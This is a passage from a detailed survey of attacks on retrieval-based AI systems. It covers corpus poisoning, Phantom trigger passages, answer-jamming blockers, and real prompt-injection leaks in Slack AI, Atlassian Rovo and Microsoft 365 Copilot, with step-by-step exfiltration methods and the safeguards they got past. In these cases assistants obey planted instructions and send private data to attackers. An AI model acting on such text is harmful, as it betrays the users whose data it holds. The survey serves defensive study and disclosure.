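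They also tried the attack on OpenWebUI, a chat application that used MiniLM by default. They loaded the seven Harry Potter books and inserted the ten passages they had built from MS-MARCO questions, each with a hostile description of Harry. The application split the text into its own chunks, sometimes joining a planted passage to part of a novel. A planted passage still reached the top three results for 65% of the 20 test questions, and 35% of the answers became negative about Harry. Without the optimised tokens, the same description came up for 5% of questions and changed no answers.

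### Keyword search and rerankers

A keyword search scores a passage by the words it shares with the question and gives more weight to rare ones. Zhong and colleagues tried to build widely retrieved passages for BM25, the standard keyword method. The optimisation produced texts such as "what" repeated 50 times, and BM25 retrieved none of them for any test question. It also retrieved none of the passages they had built for Contriever. A short passage can't contain the rare words of many questions, even though an embedding can average their meanings.

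Many systems combine both kinds of search, and *Semantic Chameleon* found that the combination blocked every gradient-guided attack in its experiments. This is good evidence that combining them stops optimised gibberish, but weaker evidence that it stops plain text aimed at one question. A PoisonedRAG passage that opens with the target question contains all its words, so a keyword search should rank it highly.

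A reranker probably helps in the same uneven way. Many rerankers process the question and the passage together, so they should score a jumble aimed at the average basketball question as irrelevant to any particular one, but they would still score a fluent false answer as relevant. A reranker can also rank only what the retriever found, and Ben-Tov and Sharif cite several earlier attacks on rerankers themselves. *ProGRank* (2026) proposes a defensive reranking step that uses signals from the retriever and needs no second language model to check the text.

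Operators can also look for passages that come up for too many unrelated questions, which researchers call hubs. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (2026) presents a scanner that found 90% of planted hubs while flagging 0.2% of the items in its test collections. *When Global Gating Is Enough* (2026) notes two limits of this approach: a hub can affect answers between being added and the next scan, and a filter has to leave alone natural hubs such as glossaries and overviews. An attacker interested in one question can avoid the check entirely by planting many documents that each come up rarely but together dominate the results for that question, as *Coverage Is Not Containment* (2026) describes.

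Defences against wide-reaching attacks are scarce. In the survey by Xu and colleagues, 31 of the 64 attack studies cover attacks on questions or records that the attacker doesn't know in advance, but only 2 of the 56 defence studies address such attacks.

### Passages that wait for a word

An attacker may prefer a passage that stays hidden until someone mentions a particular company or person. Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues (2024) built such passages in *Phantom*. They took a set of unrelated questions, made a copy of each with a trigger word added, and optimised the planted text to minimise

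average of [ score(p, question) − score(p, question + trigger) ]

where p is the planted passage. A low value means that the passage is close to questions containing the word and far from the same questions without it. Simply repeating the trigger word many times did not work, as the passage never reached the top results.

The passage also contains a command for the language model and, where the command alone does not work, a string of optimised tokens that helps to override the model's training. Phantom therefore combines poisoning with prompt injection. In the main experiments, Chaudhari and colleagues added one passage to the MS-MARCO corpus, retrieved the top five results with Contriever, and tested 25 questions for each trigger on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The passage missed the top five for at most 11% of the questions that contained its trigger.

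The evidence is clearest for biased answers. With "amazon", "lebron james" or "xbox" as the trigger, the models attacked the named company, person or product in 80% to 96% of answers, and never did so without the planted passage. Results for refusals look similar but are weaker evidence, because some models often refused anyway. The attack raised Llama 3's refusal rate from 7–19% to 75–93%, but it raised Gemma 7B's rate on questions about Spotify only from 57% to 67%.

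Chaudhari and colleagues also tried the method on NVIDIA's ChatRTX, which answers questions from files on the user's computer. They didn't know its retriever, so they optimised the passages against Contriever. One passage made the application disparage Xbox. Another, planted among the published emails of the energy company Enron, made it print all the retrieved text whenever a question contained the word "credit". These results are surprising because Zhong and colleagues found that their own passages almost never worked on retrievers they weren't built for. Two demonstrations are too few to show how often Phantom's passages would transfer.

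### A document that blocks an answer

Some attackers want to stop the system from answering rather than make it give a false answer. A restaurant owner might want an assistant to stop summarising bad reviews, or an employee might want questions about complaints to go unanswered. Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024) call this jamming. In *Machine Against the RAG*, presented at USENIX Security in 2025, they add one "blocker" document to the corpus and change nothing else.

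The blocker begins with a copy of the target question, which got it into the top five retrieved passages more than 97% of the time. The rest has to make the model decline to answer, even though the other four passages are genuine and may contain the answer. Shafran and colleagues tried three ways of writing this part. The first is a command to ignore the other passages and refuse. In the second, GPT-4 writes a text meant to lead to a refusal, much as PoisonedRAG uses a model to write text that leads to a false answer. When the question was where *Daddy's Home 2* was filmed, GPT-4 wrote that details of the location were elusive and that nobody could give an accurate answer without more data, and the system declined to answer.

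Their own method searches by trial and error, starting with 50 exclamation marks. In each round it picks one position, tries 32 random replacement tokens, and asks the system the target question once for each version. It keeps the version whose reply is closest in meaning to a chosen refusal: that there isn't enough information, that an answer might be harmful, or that it might be misleading. The finished text contains no instructions for the model and makes no sense to a person.

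This attacker must know the exact question, edit the blocker repeatedly and read the system's reply after each edit, but doesn't need to know the retriever, the model, the number of retrieved passages or the contents of the other documents. The search took 160 rounds on average, or more than 5,000 replies per blocker. The researchers could change their corpus at will, but on a service that re-indexed a page once a day, the same search would take about 14 years. Building the blocker on a private copy of the system would avoid the wait, but the copy would have to use the target's model, because blockers made for one small model jammed another at most 19% of the time. An attacker outside the laboratory would probably use a planted command or a text written by GPT-4, since neither requires any replies from the target system.

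### How often jamming worked

Shafran and colleagues count a question as jammed if the system answered it, correctly or not, before the blocker was added and didn't answer it afterwards. They left out questions the system had declined from the start, which made up 7% to 51% of the total, depending on the model, the retriever and the question set. GPT-4 Turbo judged whether each reply was an answer, with an extra check for the words "I don't know", and it agreed with human readers on over 90% of a sample.

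The ranges below cover two question sets (Natural Questions and MS-MARCO), two retrievers and the three target refusals.

| Model | Questions jammed by the trial-and-error blocker |
|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 58–72% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 51–60% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 44–73% |
| Vicuna, 7 billion | 41–54% |
| Vicuna, 13 billion | 31–50% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 28–45% |

The blocker replaces one genuine passage, and that loss alone might have caused refusals. To check, the researchers retrieved four genuine passages and no blocker. This stopped at most 10% of the answers on the three models they tested, so most of the effect comes from the blocker's text.

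The planted command was often more effective. On Natural Questions, telling the model to say it lacked information jammed 71% to 90% of questions on five of the six models, while texts written by GPT-4 jammed 1% to 53%. Training a model to ignore embedded commands weakens the planted command but not necessarily the search-built blocker. With StruQ, one such defence, the search-built blocker became more effective in eight of nine tests. SecAlign, a stronger defence, kept the blocker's success rate between 5% and 20%. Each of those tests used only 20 questions.

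Blockers are also fragile. When GPT-4 Turbo reworded the target question, the jamming rate fell to 16% or less, whereas PoisonedRAG's passages kept most of their effect. Adding two more blockers for the same question made the attack less successful, apparently because separately optimised texts interfered with one another. Retrieving ten passages instead of five reduced the jamming rate from 66% to 51% for the smaller Llama 2 and from 39% to 26% for the smaller Vicuna.

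The evidence on larger models is limited. Blockers built for the six small models jammed at most 13% of questions on eight larger ones, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the researchers ran a shortened search directly against three commercial models, it jammed three of ten questions on both GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and one of ten on GPT-4o. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier.

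### Turning caution against the system

Developers tell RAG systems to decline when the evidence is missing so that they don't make up an answer. Shafran and colleagues' prompt told the model to use only the supplied passages and to reply "I don't know" if they were insufficient. A blocker exploits that rule by making the evidence look inadequate. GPT-4's text about the film location claimed that nobody had the information, which led the model to decline. Chaudhari and colleagues suspect that the same tendency to decline explains Phantom's refusals, which needed no optimised tokens to override the models' training.

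An attacker can also block an answer by exploiting safety training, because a model trained to refuse harmful requests may refuse a harmless question if the text around it looks dangerous. *Hoist with His Own Petard* (2025) proposes planting simple forbidden requests in the corpus so that the model's safeguards block the user's ordinary question. Safeguards can misfire even without an attacker. In Shafran and colleagues' tests, Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to say where *Sex and the City* takes place because a filter classed the question as sexually explicit.

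Shafran and colleagues argue that models with better safety scores are easier to jam. Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters scored best overall on DecodingTrust, a trustworthiness benchmark, and was the most vulnerable to jamming. But that comparison covers only three models, one of them in a different version, and the researchers found no such relationship with other safety benchmarks. Their search also stopped as soon as "I don't know" appeared in a reply, whichever refusal it targeted. Many of the blockers aimed at a safety refusal may therefore have worked by making evidence seem missing. The experiments show that blockers can exploit a model's readiness to refuse, but not how much of that readiness comes from safety training.

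### Noticing and tracing a refusal

Shafran and colleagues argue that a refusal is stealthier than a wrong answer, because it contains no claim to check and models often decline for innocent reasons. They did not test this on users, and the argument is only partly convincing. A refusal is harder to recognise as an attack, especially in a system that already declines many questions. But users can see at once that their question is unanswered and look elsewhere, while they may never discover that a fluent answer is wrong.

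Once somebody has reported a wrong answer, it is usually easier to trace than an "I don't know", because it contains a specific claim that the operator can search for in the corpus. To trace an "I don't know", the operator can remove the retrieved passages one at a time and ask the question again, provided the system keeps a record of the passages behind each reply. With five retrieved passages and one blocker, five trials should be enough to find it. Tran and colleagues treat tracing a failure to its source as a separate stage of defence, but the operator first has to suspect a failure. A sudden rise in refusals about one company or product would be a good reason to look, and an operator can count refusals automatically, without knowing the right answers.

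## Slack AI and Atlassian Rovo: hostile text inside a shared workspace

The Phantom attack made ChatRTX print the text it had retrieved, but only on the screen of the person who had asked. To steal that text, an attacker also needs a way to send it out. Workplace assistants can provide one, because many write answers with working links and some can open web addresses themselves. In August 2024, the security company PromptArmor demonstrated a leak in Slack AI that required the user to click a link. Two years later it demonstrated a leak in Atlassian's assistant, Rovo, which opened the attacker's address without a click. PromptArmor sells monitoring of the AI features in other companies' products, so it gains from alarming findings, and it matters which details the vendors or other researchers have confirmed.

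### From a private channel to a link

Slack is a messaging service in which the members of an organisation share a workspace and post in channels. Anyone in the workspace can search and read a public channel without joining it, but only members of a private channel can read it. Slack AI answers questions about these messages. The programmer Simon Willison (2024), in *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection*, describes it as a RAG-style search over the public and private data a user can access.

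PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* sets out an attack by one member of a workspace on another:

1. The victim saves an API key, a string that works like a password for a program, in a private channel that has no other members.
2. The attacker creates a public channel, also with no other members, and posts one message. It opens with the name of the key and then tells the model what to reply: a false loading error, followed by a link inviting the reader to log in again. The link leads to the attacker's website, and its address ends in a placeholder word, which the model is to replace with the key.
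3. The victim asks Slack AI for the key. The search finds both messages, and both go into the prompt.
4. The model follows the attacker's instruction. The victim sees the error and the link instead of the key.
5. The victim clicks the link. The browser requests the full address, including the key, from the attacker's server, which records it in a log.

Like a PoisonedRAG passage, the attacker's message has one part for retrieval (the name of the key) and one for the answer. But where a PoisonedRAG passage contains the answer the attacker wants, this message leaves a gap for the model to fill from someone else's text, so the attacker doesn't need to know the secret in advance. PromptArmor stresses that this differs from posting a request for the key, because the message works without any person reading or obeying it.

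A web address can carry the key because the part after a question mark can hold data, such as search terms. Slack displayed only the link's text, so the victim had to hover over it to see the address. Even a cautious user might not have checked, since the link came from the company's own assistant in reply to their question.

### No permission was broken

| Text | Could the victim read it? | Could the attacker read it? |
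|---|---|---|
| Victim's private message with the key | yes | no |
| Attacker's message in the public channel | yes | yes |
| Slack AI's answer, with the key in the link | yes | no |
| Request that the victim's click sends | yes | yes |

Slack AI searched on the victim's behalf and returned two messages that the victim was entitled to read. It never showed the attacker the private channel. If the attacker had asked for the key, a permission check at retrieval should have withheld it. Such a check compares a document with the person asking, and it gave the right result for both messages. The key leaked because the model then let one author's text determine what it did with another's. The victim unknowingly sent the key out by clicking a link that any user may click.

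Slack could have kept the attacker's message out of this prompt by searching only channels the victim had joined. That would have removed a useful feature, since people often search public channels for answers from teams they don't belong to. The attacker could also still have posted in a public channel the victim had joined, though someone would have been more likely to notice. In PromptArmor's version, detection was unlikely because other users would see the one-member channel only if they searched for it.

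### The citation pointed to the wrong place

Slack AI's answer had one citation, to the victim's private channel. It did not cite the attacker's message, which had contributed nearly all of the answer. PromptArmor argues that Slack AI should cite every message that contributes to an answer. The citation probably made the false error message more convincing, because it led to the message in which the victim had saved the key.

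The attacker's message also didn't appear on the first page of search results, so the victim would have had to scroll through later pages to find it. The first page did show other messages about API keys. PromptArmor takes this as a sign that an attacker could steal secrets without naming them. That is plausible for a search that matches by meaning, but PromptArmor didn't demonstrate it.

These omissions make the attack hard to trace. An operator could find a blocker document by testing the retrieved passages one at a time, but that requires a record of what went into the prompt, which Slack AI's citations did not provide. An investigator who followed the citation would have reached the victim's own channel and found only a legitimate message. Slack may keep fuller logs internally, so PromptArmor's evidence shows that the attack is hard for users to trace, but not necessarily for Slack's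 engineers.

In PromptArmor's second demonstration, which needed no secret, the attacker again posts in a public channel with no other members, but this time the message names a person, such as the victim's manager. When the victim asks Slack AI to summarise that person's messages for the day, it answers with a link to the attacker's site and the same invitation to log in again. The name determines who sees the attack, as the trigger words do in Phantom. PromptArmor suggests that an attacker could target an executive by naming someone whose messages the executive is likely to ask about.

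In this case Slack AI did cite the attacker's channel. PromptArmor concludes that the citations are "fairly stochastic", meaning partly random, though it describes only two examples. More simply, the difference may be that the phishing answer had no other source, while the first answer contained a key that came from the private channel. If so, Slack AI was citing the source of the facts but not the source of the instructions, which is what someone tracing an attack most needs to know.

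### Files as another way in

On 14 August 2024, the day PromptArmor reported the problem, Slack AI began to include uploaded files and connected drives in its answers. PromptArmor warned that an attacker might no longer need a Slack account. Someone could hide an instruction in a PDF, for instance in white text, and wait for an employee to download it and upload it to Slack. PromptArmor thought this "highly likely" to work but did not try it, having finished testing before the change. It advised administrators to restrict the feature, which Slack's settings allowed. SC Media, a security news site, asked Salesforce, which owns Slack, about the risk from files and reported no reply to that question.

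### Two accounts of the same flaw

PromptArmor and Slack exchanged questions and evidence for several days. On 19 August Slack replied that the evidence was insufficient. According to PromptArmor, Slack said the information in the first video came from a public channel, as the citation showed, and that letting all members search public channels was "intended behavior".

That reply is hard to reconcile with PromptArmor's published account, in which the key was in a private channel and the citation pointed there. The video may have shown another run, or the phishing attack, where the citation did lead to a public channel. Either way, Slack was defending the victim's right to read public messages, which PromptArmor had not disputed. Willison took the reply as evidence that Slack did not yet understand the nature or severity of the problem, but PromptArmor said Slack's security team had replied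 promptly and made a real effort to understand it.

PromptArmor published its findings on 20 August, and Slack deployed a patch the same day. The next day, Slack (2024) said that, under "very limited and specific circumstances", someone with an account in the same workspace "could phish users for certain data". ITPro's *Hackers could dupe Slack's AI features to expose private channel messages* reports a similar statement from a spokesperson, who said the attacker could use a phishing link to trick a colleague into sharing sensitive data.

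PromptArmor overstated the risk when it claimed that attackers could steal "anything a user puts in a private Slack channel". The victim first had to ask a question that retrieved both the secret and the attacker's message. The model then had to follow the attacker's instructions, and the victim had to click a link. PromptArmor did not report how often the model followed the instructions. Slack described these conditions accurately, and it was also right that the attacker needed an account for the attack PromptArmor tested.

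"Phishing" is a misleading word for the first demonstration, because Slack's own assistant had already copied the secret into the link and the victim only had to click it. In ordinary phishing, the victim is fooled into handing over the secret, for example by typing a password into a false login page. Training staff not to enter passwords on unfamiliar sites would therefore not have helped. The attack requires an account in the workspace, but in a large company one disgruntled employee or one stolen login would be enough.

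Slack also said it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data. This is only mildly reassuring, because ordinary access records would show a user asking about their own message, and the click would go straight from the user's browser to the attacker's server. Slack did not explain what the patch changed, so outsiders cannot tell whether it addressed the model following injected instructions, the links, or something narrower. Slack did not directly confirm to SC Media that the patch fixed PromptArmor's finding, but its statement mentions a researcher's post of 20 August, so it almost certainly meant the same flaw.

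### Rovo opens the address itself

Atlassian makes Jira, where teams track work as "tickets", and Confluence, where they write shared documents. Its assistant, Rovo, searches both and can act on what it finds. It also connects to outside services. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant* lists Slack, Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace among them, and reports that Atlassian's catalogue of connectors covers more than 50 platforms.

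In PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, the victim uploads a file called "Backlog Guide", which contains a hidden instruction, and asks Rovo to organise some Jira tickets. Rovo searches Jira and Confluence to do this. It then follows the hidden instruction by adding the contents of tickets and documents to the end of the attacker's web address and opening that address with its tool for reading web pages. The attacker finds the text in the website's log.

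Rovo did not ask the victim to approve the request, whereas a Slack user who hovered over the link or ignored it would have kept the key safe. The attack on Rovo also left less evidence. When the victim reopened the chat, it showed sensible suggestions for the tickets but no trace of the web request, so there wasn't even a misleading citation to investigate.

PromptArmor calls the attack "zero-click". The Hacker News (2026), a security news site, objects that the victim still has to give Rovo the hostile file and make a request. Both have some merit. The victim has to take those two steps, but they are ordinary work, and the data then leaves without any further action by the victim.

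Retrieval also plays a smaller part than it did in Slack, because Rovo retrieved the private tickets and documents but the victim supplied the hostile text directly. PromptArmor says that the source of the instruction doesn't matter and names support tickets, connected services and web pages as alternatives, but its published demonstration uses only the file. An earlier proof of concept, which Willison (2025) summarises in *Cato CTRL™ Threat Research*, makes the support-ticket route believable. An outsider submits a support ticket containing an instruction. An employee then uses an AI tool connected to Atlassian's products, and the tool carries out the instruction with the employee's access. The data could leave through the outsider's own ticket, so an attacker may not need an outside website if the workspace has a place that both the attacker and employees can read.

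### A switch that left the exit open

The attack still worked when PromptArmor turned off Rovo's web search for the whole organisation. The setting stopped Rovo from searching the web but did not remove its separate tool for opening search results. An administrator could reasonably have thought that the setting cut Rovo off from the web. According to The Hacker News, Atlassian does not say on its page for the setting whether it covers addresses that Rovo composes and opens by itself.

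Opening a web page sends its address to whoever runs the site. Developers may overlook this kind of leak because they think of opening a page as a way to bring information in. PromptArmor found nothing to stop Rovo from opening an address it had just written. If Rovo could open only addresses that the user typed or a search engine returned, it could not have sent private text in one. Its choice among those addresses could still reveal something, but the leak would be narrower. PromptArmor also notes that Rovo displays images from addresses in its answers, which is another known way to leak data, but it did not test a complete attack on Rovo using images.

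According to The Hacker News, the attack reaches only data that the signed-in victim can read, which is also the limit in Slack. PromptArmor did not show a way around Atlassian's permissions. But one person's access can cover a great deal when the assistant is connected to a company's tickets, documents and mail.

A few months before PromptArmor's report, a volunteer on Atlassian's customer forum answered "No" when asked whether hidden instructions in a file could trick Rovo. In *Can Rovo Be Tricked by Malicious Files?*, Colon (2026) wrote that Rovo handles such text as data, not commands, and quoted Atlassian's guidance that AI features cannot bypass a product's permissions. PromptArmor's demonstration contradicts the first claim. The second may well be true, but permission limits don't stop an attack that stays within the victim's permissions. The volunteer was not speaking for Atlassian,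 which had warned customers in a note about connecting outside AI tools to its products that models are "highly susceptible to unexpected instructions".

### What Atlassian has fixed

Atlassian has fixed a different flaw in Rovo, which is easy to confuse with the one PromptArmor found. Varonis, another security company, discovered this flaw and named it RovoBlast. A link to Rovo could contain a complete prompt, and a single click made Rovo follow the attacker's instructions with the victim's access. Both attacks ended with Rovo sending company data to an outside server, but in RovoBlast the hostile text came from the link rather than a retrieved document.

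| Finding | Reported to the vendor | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Slack AI, message in a public channel | 14 August 2024 | patch on 20 August 2024 |
| Rovo, prompt in a link (Varonis) | 4 November 2025 | fix on 8 July 2026 |
| Rovo, instruction in a file (PromptArmor) | 23 May 2026 | case number on 25 May; no confirmed fix |

The dates for the link flaw come from Bugcrowd's *One-Click Data Exfiltration via rovoChatPrompt URL Parameter (Confluence / Rovo)* (2026), a record on a platform that pays researchers for reporting flaws. It also states that the person who reported the flaw checked the fix. PromptArmor's finding has no such record. PromptArmor says it wrote to Atlassian again on 4 June and 29 July, heard nothing more, and published on 5 August while Rovo was still vulnerable. Atlassian had fixed the link flaw four weeks earlier, but neither disclosure says whether that fix affected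 instructions in files. As of 8 August, The Hacker News could not confirm a fix for the problem PromptArmor found, and Atlassian does not appear to have replied publicly since.

Varonis's work makes PromptArmor's report more credible, because a second company independently got Rovo to gather private data and send it out, and Atlassian accepted that finding as a flaw. Only PromptArmor has reported that the attack works with web search off. Neither Varonis nor PromptArmor reported that anyone had used its technique against a real organisation.

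Until Atlassian confirms a fix for the file route, customers have no patch to install, but they can limit what an attack could reach. They can disconnect services that Rovo doesn't need, and Varonis recommends keeping legal, personnel and financial records out of its reach. The Hacker News reports that Rovo is on by default in Atlassian's paid plans and that administrators can block it for individual apps. On a site with several Jira products, administrators need to block Rovo for all of them, because its search and chat stay available while any one still has it enabled.

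## Microsoft 365 Copilot and bunq: messages from outsiders in private data

PromptArmor's attack on Slack AI required an account in the victim's workspace, but an attacker needs only the victim's email address to reach an assistant that searches a mailbox. In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research group of the company Aim Security, reported to Microsoft that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak private data. The flaw, which Aim Labs named EchoLeak, is listed in the public catalogue of security flaws as CVE-2025-32711.

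Copilot is the assistant in Microsoft's office software. In Aim Labs' own account, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, Ravia (2025) describes it as a RAG chatbot that only an organisation's employees can use and that searches the user's mailbox, stored files, internal sites and Teams chats.

### From the inbox to the attacker's server

The attack has four steps:

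1. An outsider sends an employee an email containing instructions. They look like instructions to the employee.
2. The employee later asks Copilot about a subject the email mentions. The search returns the email along with internal documents, and all of them go into the prompt.
3. The model follows the instructions. It picks the most sensitive item in the prompt and writes it into the address of an image.
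4. The employee's browser loads the image in order to display the answer, and the request carries the item to the attacker.

The victim in the Slack attack had to click a link, but browsers load images automatically. The employee doesn't have to open the email either.

Aim Labs calls the attack "zero-click", though the victim still has to make a request, as with Rovo. In Aim's video, the victim asks Copilot about a subject from the email, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, instead gives the impression that Copilot scans mail in the background and acts on what it finds. The video is the better guide, because Aim Labs put a good deal of work into making the email match more questions, which would have been pointless if Copilot acted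 on every email.

The attack can also leak only what is in the prompt, which Ravia lists as the chat so far, the documents Copilot has retrieved, and details such as the names of the user and the organisation. A question about holiday rules mostly retrieves documents about holiday rules, so the worst case is probably a long conversation that has already included something confidential. Like the Slack attack, this one broke no access permissions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* quotes Aim Labs as saying that Copilot lets users reach only their own files.

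### The safeguards that failed

Microsoft had expected attacks of this kind and had several protections in place.

| Safeguard | Purpose | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | Block hostile instructions before the model reads them | The email never mentioned AI and read like a request to a colleague |
| Link redaction | Remove links to outside sites from answers | It missed a less common way of writing links and images |
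| Content policy | Let the browser load images only from approved sites | An approved Microsoft service would fetch outside addresses on request |
| Source citations | Let the user see where an answer came from | The email asked its reader not to mention it |

The gap in link redaction was an ordinary programming oversight, and Microsoft could close it by covering the missing notation. The classifier's failure is harder to fix. Business email is full of instructions to the reader, so a filter that blocked every email containing them would block much of the mailbox. Ravia considers attack emails written this way inherently difficult, though not impossible, to detect, and adds that developers lack good collections of real attacks for training classifiers.

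The content policy failed because it checked only the browser's own request, which went to a Microsoft Teams service that fetches outside content. That service then contacted the attacker's server. Aim Labs had earlier found a similar route through SharePoint, Microsoft's system for internal sites, but it worked only if the victim accepted an invitation from the attacker.

Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, separate two stages of the attack. Getting past the classifier and the link redaction was enough to leak data if the user clicked a link, much as in the Slack attack. The image and the Teams service then removed the need for a click. Reddy and Gujral, whose paper is a later case study from George Washington University, credit Aim Labs with discovering EchoLeak, though some accounts wrongly credit Reddy and Gujral.

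They also call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection used to take data out of a production AI system, but similar flaws had already been found. Slack had patched its flaw five months before Aim Labs reported EchoLeak, and *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a closer predecessor in Copilot itself. In that attack, a hostile email made Copilot collect data from the inbox and hide it as invisible characters in a link for the user to click. A researcher found the flaw in February 2024, and Microsoft fixed it that July. Ravia makes the narrower claim that earlier attacks needed the user to point the chatbot at a hostile source or could take only certain data.

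### RAG spraying

The attack works only if Copilot retrieves the email. An email on one subject matches few questions, so Aim Labs used what it calls RAG spraying, which means covering many subjects so that some part of the hostile text lies close to whatever the victim asks. The attacker can send many emails, or one long email that the system will cut into chunks. Aim Labs chose the long email, and each section opened as a guide to a different subject, such as staff onboarding or leave of absence, then repeated the same instructions.

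Suppose Copilot ranks chunks by the similarity of their embeddings to the question's. (Ravia makes the same assumption, because Microsoft hasn't published how Copilot's search works.) An email with chunks c₁ to cₙ then reaches the prompt for question q when

max over i of sim(q, cᵢ) > t(q)

where sim is the similarity score and t(q) is the score of the lowest-ranked genuine passage that would otherwise have made the top-k. Only the email's best chunk matters. Another section can raise the left side and can never lower it, so the attacker loses nothing by adding sections that match no question. The scores below are invented.

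| Question | Score to beat | Email on onboarding only | Sprayed email, best chunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do I set up a new colleague? | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| How much leave can I carry over? | 0.73 | 0.42 | 0.77 |
| What did the client say about our price? | 0.75 | 0.31 | 0.45 |

Spraying works for the second question but not the third, because it covers only subjects the attacker thought of. Onboarding and leave are good guesses, since nearly every company has documents about them. Unlike Zhong and colleagues' widely retrieved passages, a sprayed email can be written in plain English without access to the retriever's parameters.

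Aim Labs had considered a more elaborate method, sending copies of one text with altered spelling. The model could still interpret each copy, but the copies would have different embeddings. In a test with one of OpenAI's encoders, the similarity between a text and its altered copy fell as low as 0.7, lower than the similarity between a phrase about greeting cards and one about the philosophy of science. (An encoder that scores unrelated phrases above 0.7 crowds its embeddings together, as E5 did in Ben-Tov and Sharif's tests.) The researchers dropped the idea because they didn't know which encoder Copilot used. It might not have worked well anyway, because a copy whose embedding is far from the original's isn't necessarily close to anything a user would ask.

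Ravia reports that the sprayed email came up for questions on various topics but doesn't say how often. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, give some reason to think that retrieval is a real obstacle. They planted hostile instructions in 11 standard search collections, without adding text to make them easier to retrieve, and ordinary questions never retrieved them. Putting the question in front of the instruction helped only modestly. The same technique worked far better in PoisonedRAG, probably because the rest of each passage was about the question's subject, while an instruction to steal data is not.

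Chang and colleagues overcome this obstacle by putting a short string of optimised tokens in front of the instructions. They start with every token equally likely in every position, draw a batch of random strings, and score each one by embedding it with the instructions and comparing the result with the target question. They keep the best-scoring strings, make the tokens in them more likely, and draw again. As few as ten tokens brought the text into the top results nearly every time across eight embedding models, and the search cost as little as $0.21 per question on OpenAI's models. In a mailbox full of relevant mail, one such email led a group of agents running on GPT-4o to send out SSH keys, files that give access to other computers, in about 80% of trials.

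This attacker needs to know the question and have access to the embedding model, though not its parameters. Aim Labs had neither the question nor that access for Copilot. Spraying is cruder and suits an outsider who knows only that the target is a company with employees.

### Five months and two severity scores

Goldman reports that Microsoft first attempted a fix in April 2025 and found further problems in May. It finished the fix that month, and Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June. Adir Gruss, Aim Security's co-founder, said the process took unusually long, partly because Microsoft had to find the right teams and explain a new kind of flaw to them. Customers didn't have to install anything because Microsoft runs the service. Aim Labs knew of no setting that customers could have used to stop the attack before the fix.

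Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5 (high). The record in GCVE (2025), a public database of security flaws, lists the judgements behind both scores. Both scorers agreed that an attacker could exploit the flaw over the network with little difficulty, without an account or any action by a user, and could seriously damage confidentiality. Microsoft also judged that the flaw harmed something beyond the vulnerable component and allowed some tampering with data. People could reasonably disagree about whether leaking a user's files counts as harm beyond the assistant. Neither score measures how often the attack would succeed.

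Microsoft told Goldman that it had fixed the problem before customers were affected, and SC Media reports that Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw. In its statement to Goldman, Microsoft did not explain how it had checked. But it was better placed to check than Slack had been, because any stolen data would have passed through Microsoft's own Teams service.

### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

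A few days after the disclosure, Willison (2025) described in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* the three conditions that together make such leaks possible: the system has access to private data, reads text that an attacker can influence, and can communicate with the outside. An email assistant meets the first two by design, and developers can easily add the third by accident.

Ravia proposes another description, "LLM scope violation", for cases where untrusted text makes a model use trusted data without the user's consent. Willison (2025), commenting on *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’*, doubts that this is a new pattern or needs a name, since it has the same cause as all prompt injection. He is right about the cause, but the term is still somewhat useful to defenders because it suggests a rule that software outside the model could enforce: text from outside the company may not determine what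 happens to data from inside it. Designs that track data by its origin try to enforce this rule.

Willison's list is more practical for someone who has to secure an existing product, since removing any one of the three elements prevents the leak. Without private data, an assistant would have little to do. A security officer quoted by SC Media recommends excluding outside email from the search, but many employees would then lose answers about their customers and suppliers. The remaining option is to block the route by which data leaves, and Willison observes that vendors usually do this when researchers report a leak.

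*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. A crafted email led the agent to search the inbox and open a web address containing what it found. The request came from OpenAI's servers rather than the user's computer, so the user's browser and their company's monitoring might have no record of it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, about two months after receiving the report.

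### SearchLeak: a link instead of an email

A separate Copilot flaw also put private data into an image address, as EchoLeak did. Varonis, the company that found the link flaw in Atlassian's Rovo, disclosed it in *SearchLeak* (June 2026). The attacker sends the victim a link to Copilot's genuine search page, with instructions in the part of the address meant for a search query. When the victim clicks, Copilot treats the query as a command, searches the victim's mail, and writes what it finds into an image address.

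Microsoft's safeguard turned such images into harmless text, but only once the answer was complete. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so by then it had already requested the image. The request went to Bing, an approved site, whose image search fetched the attacker's address.

| | EchoLeak | SearchLeak |
|---|---|---|
| CVE number | CVE-2025-32711 | CVE-2026-42824 |
| Found by | Aim Labs | Varonis |
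| Where the instructions were | in an email that Copilot retrieved | in a link |
| What retrieval supplied | the instructions and the private data | the private data |
| What the victim did | asked Copilot a question | clicked the link |
| Service that contacted the attacker | Teams | Bing |
| Microsoft's score | 9.3 | 6.5 |

SearchLeak is prompt injection without a poisoned corpus. Scanning every email and document for hostile text would not have stopped it, and neither would excluding outside mail from the search. The attacker also did not need spraying, because the instructions went straight into the prompt and could tell Copilot what to look for. In that respect it was the more flexible attack, but it required the victim to click, and each click gave them a chance to notice something odd.

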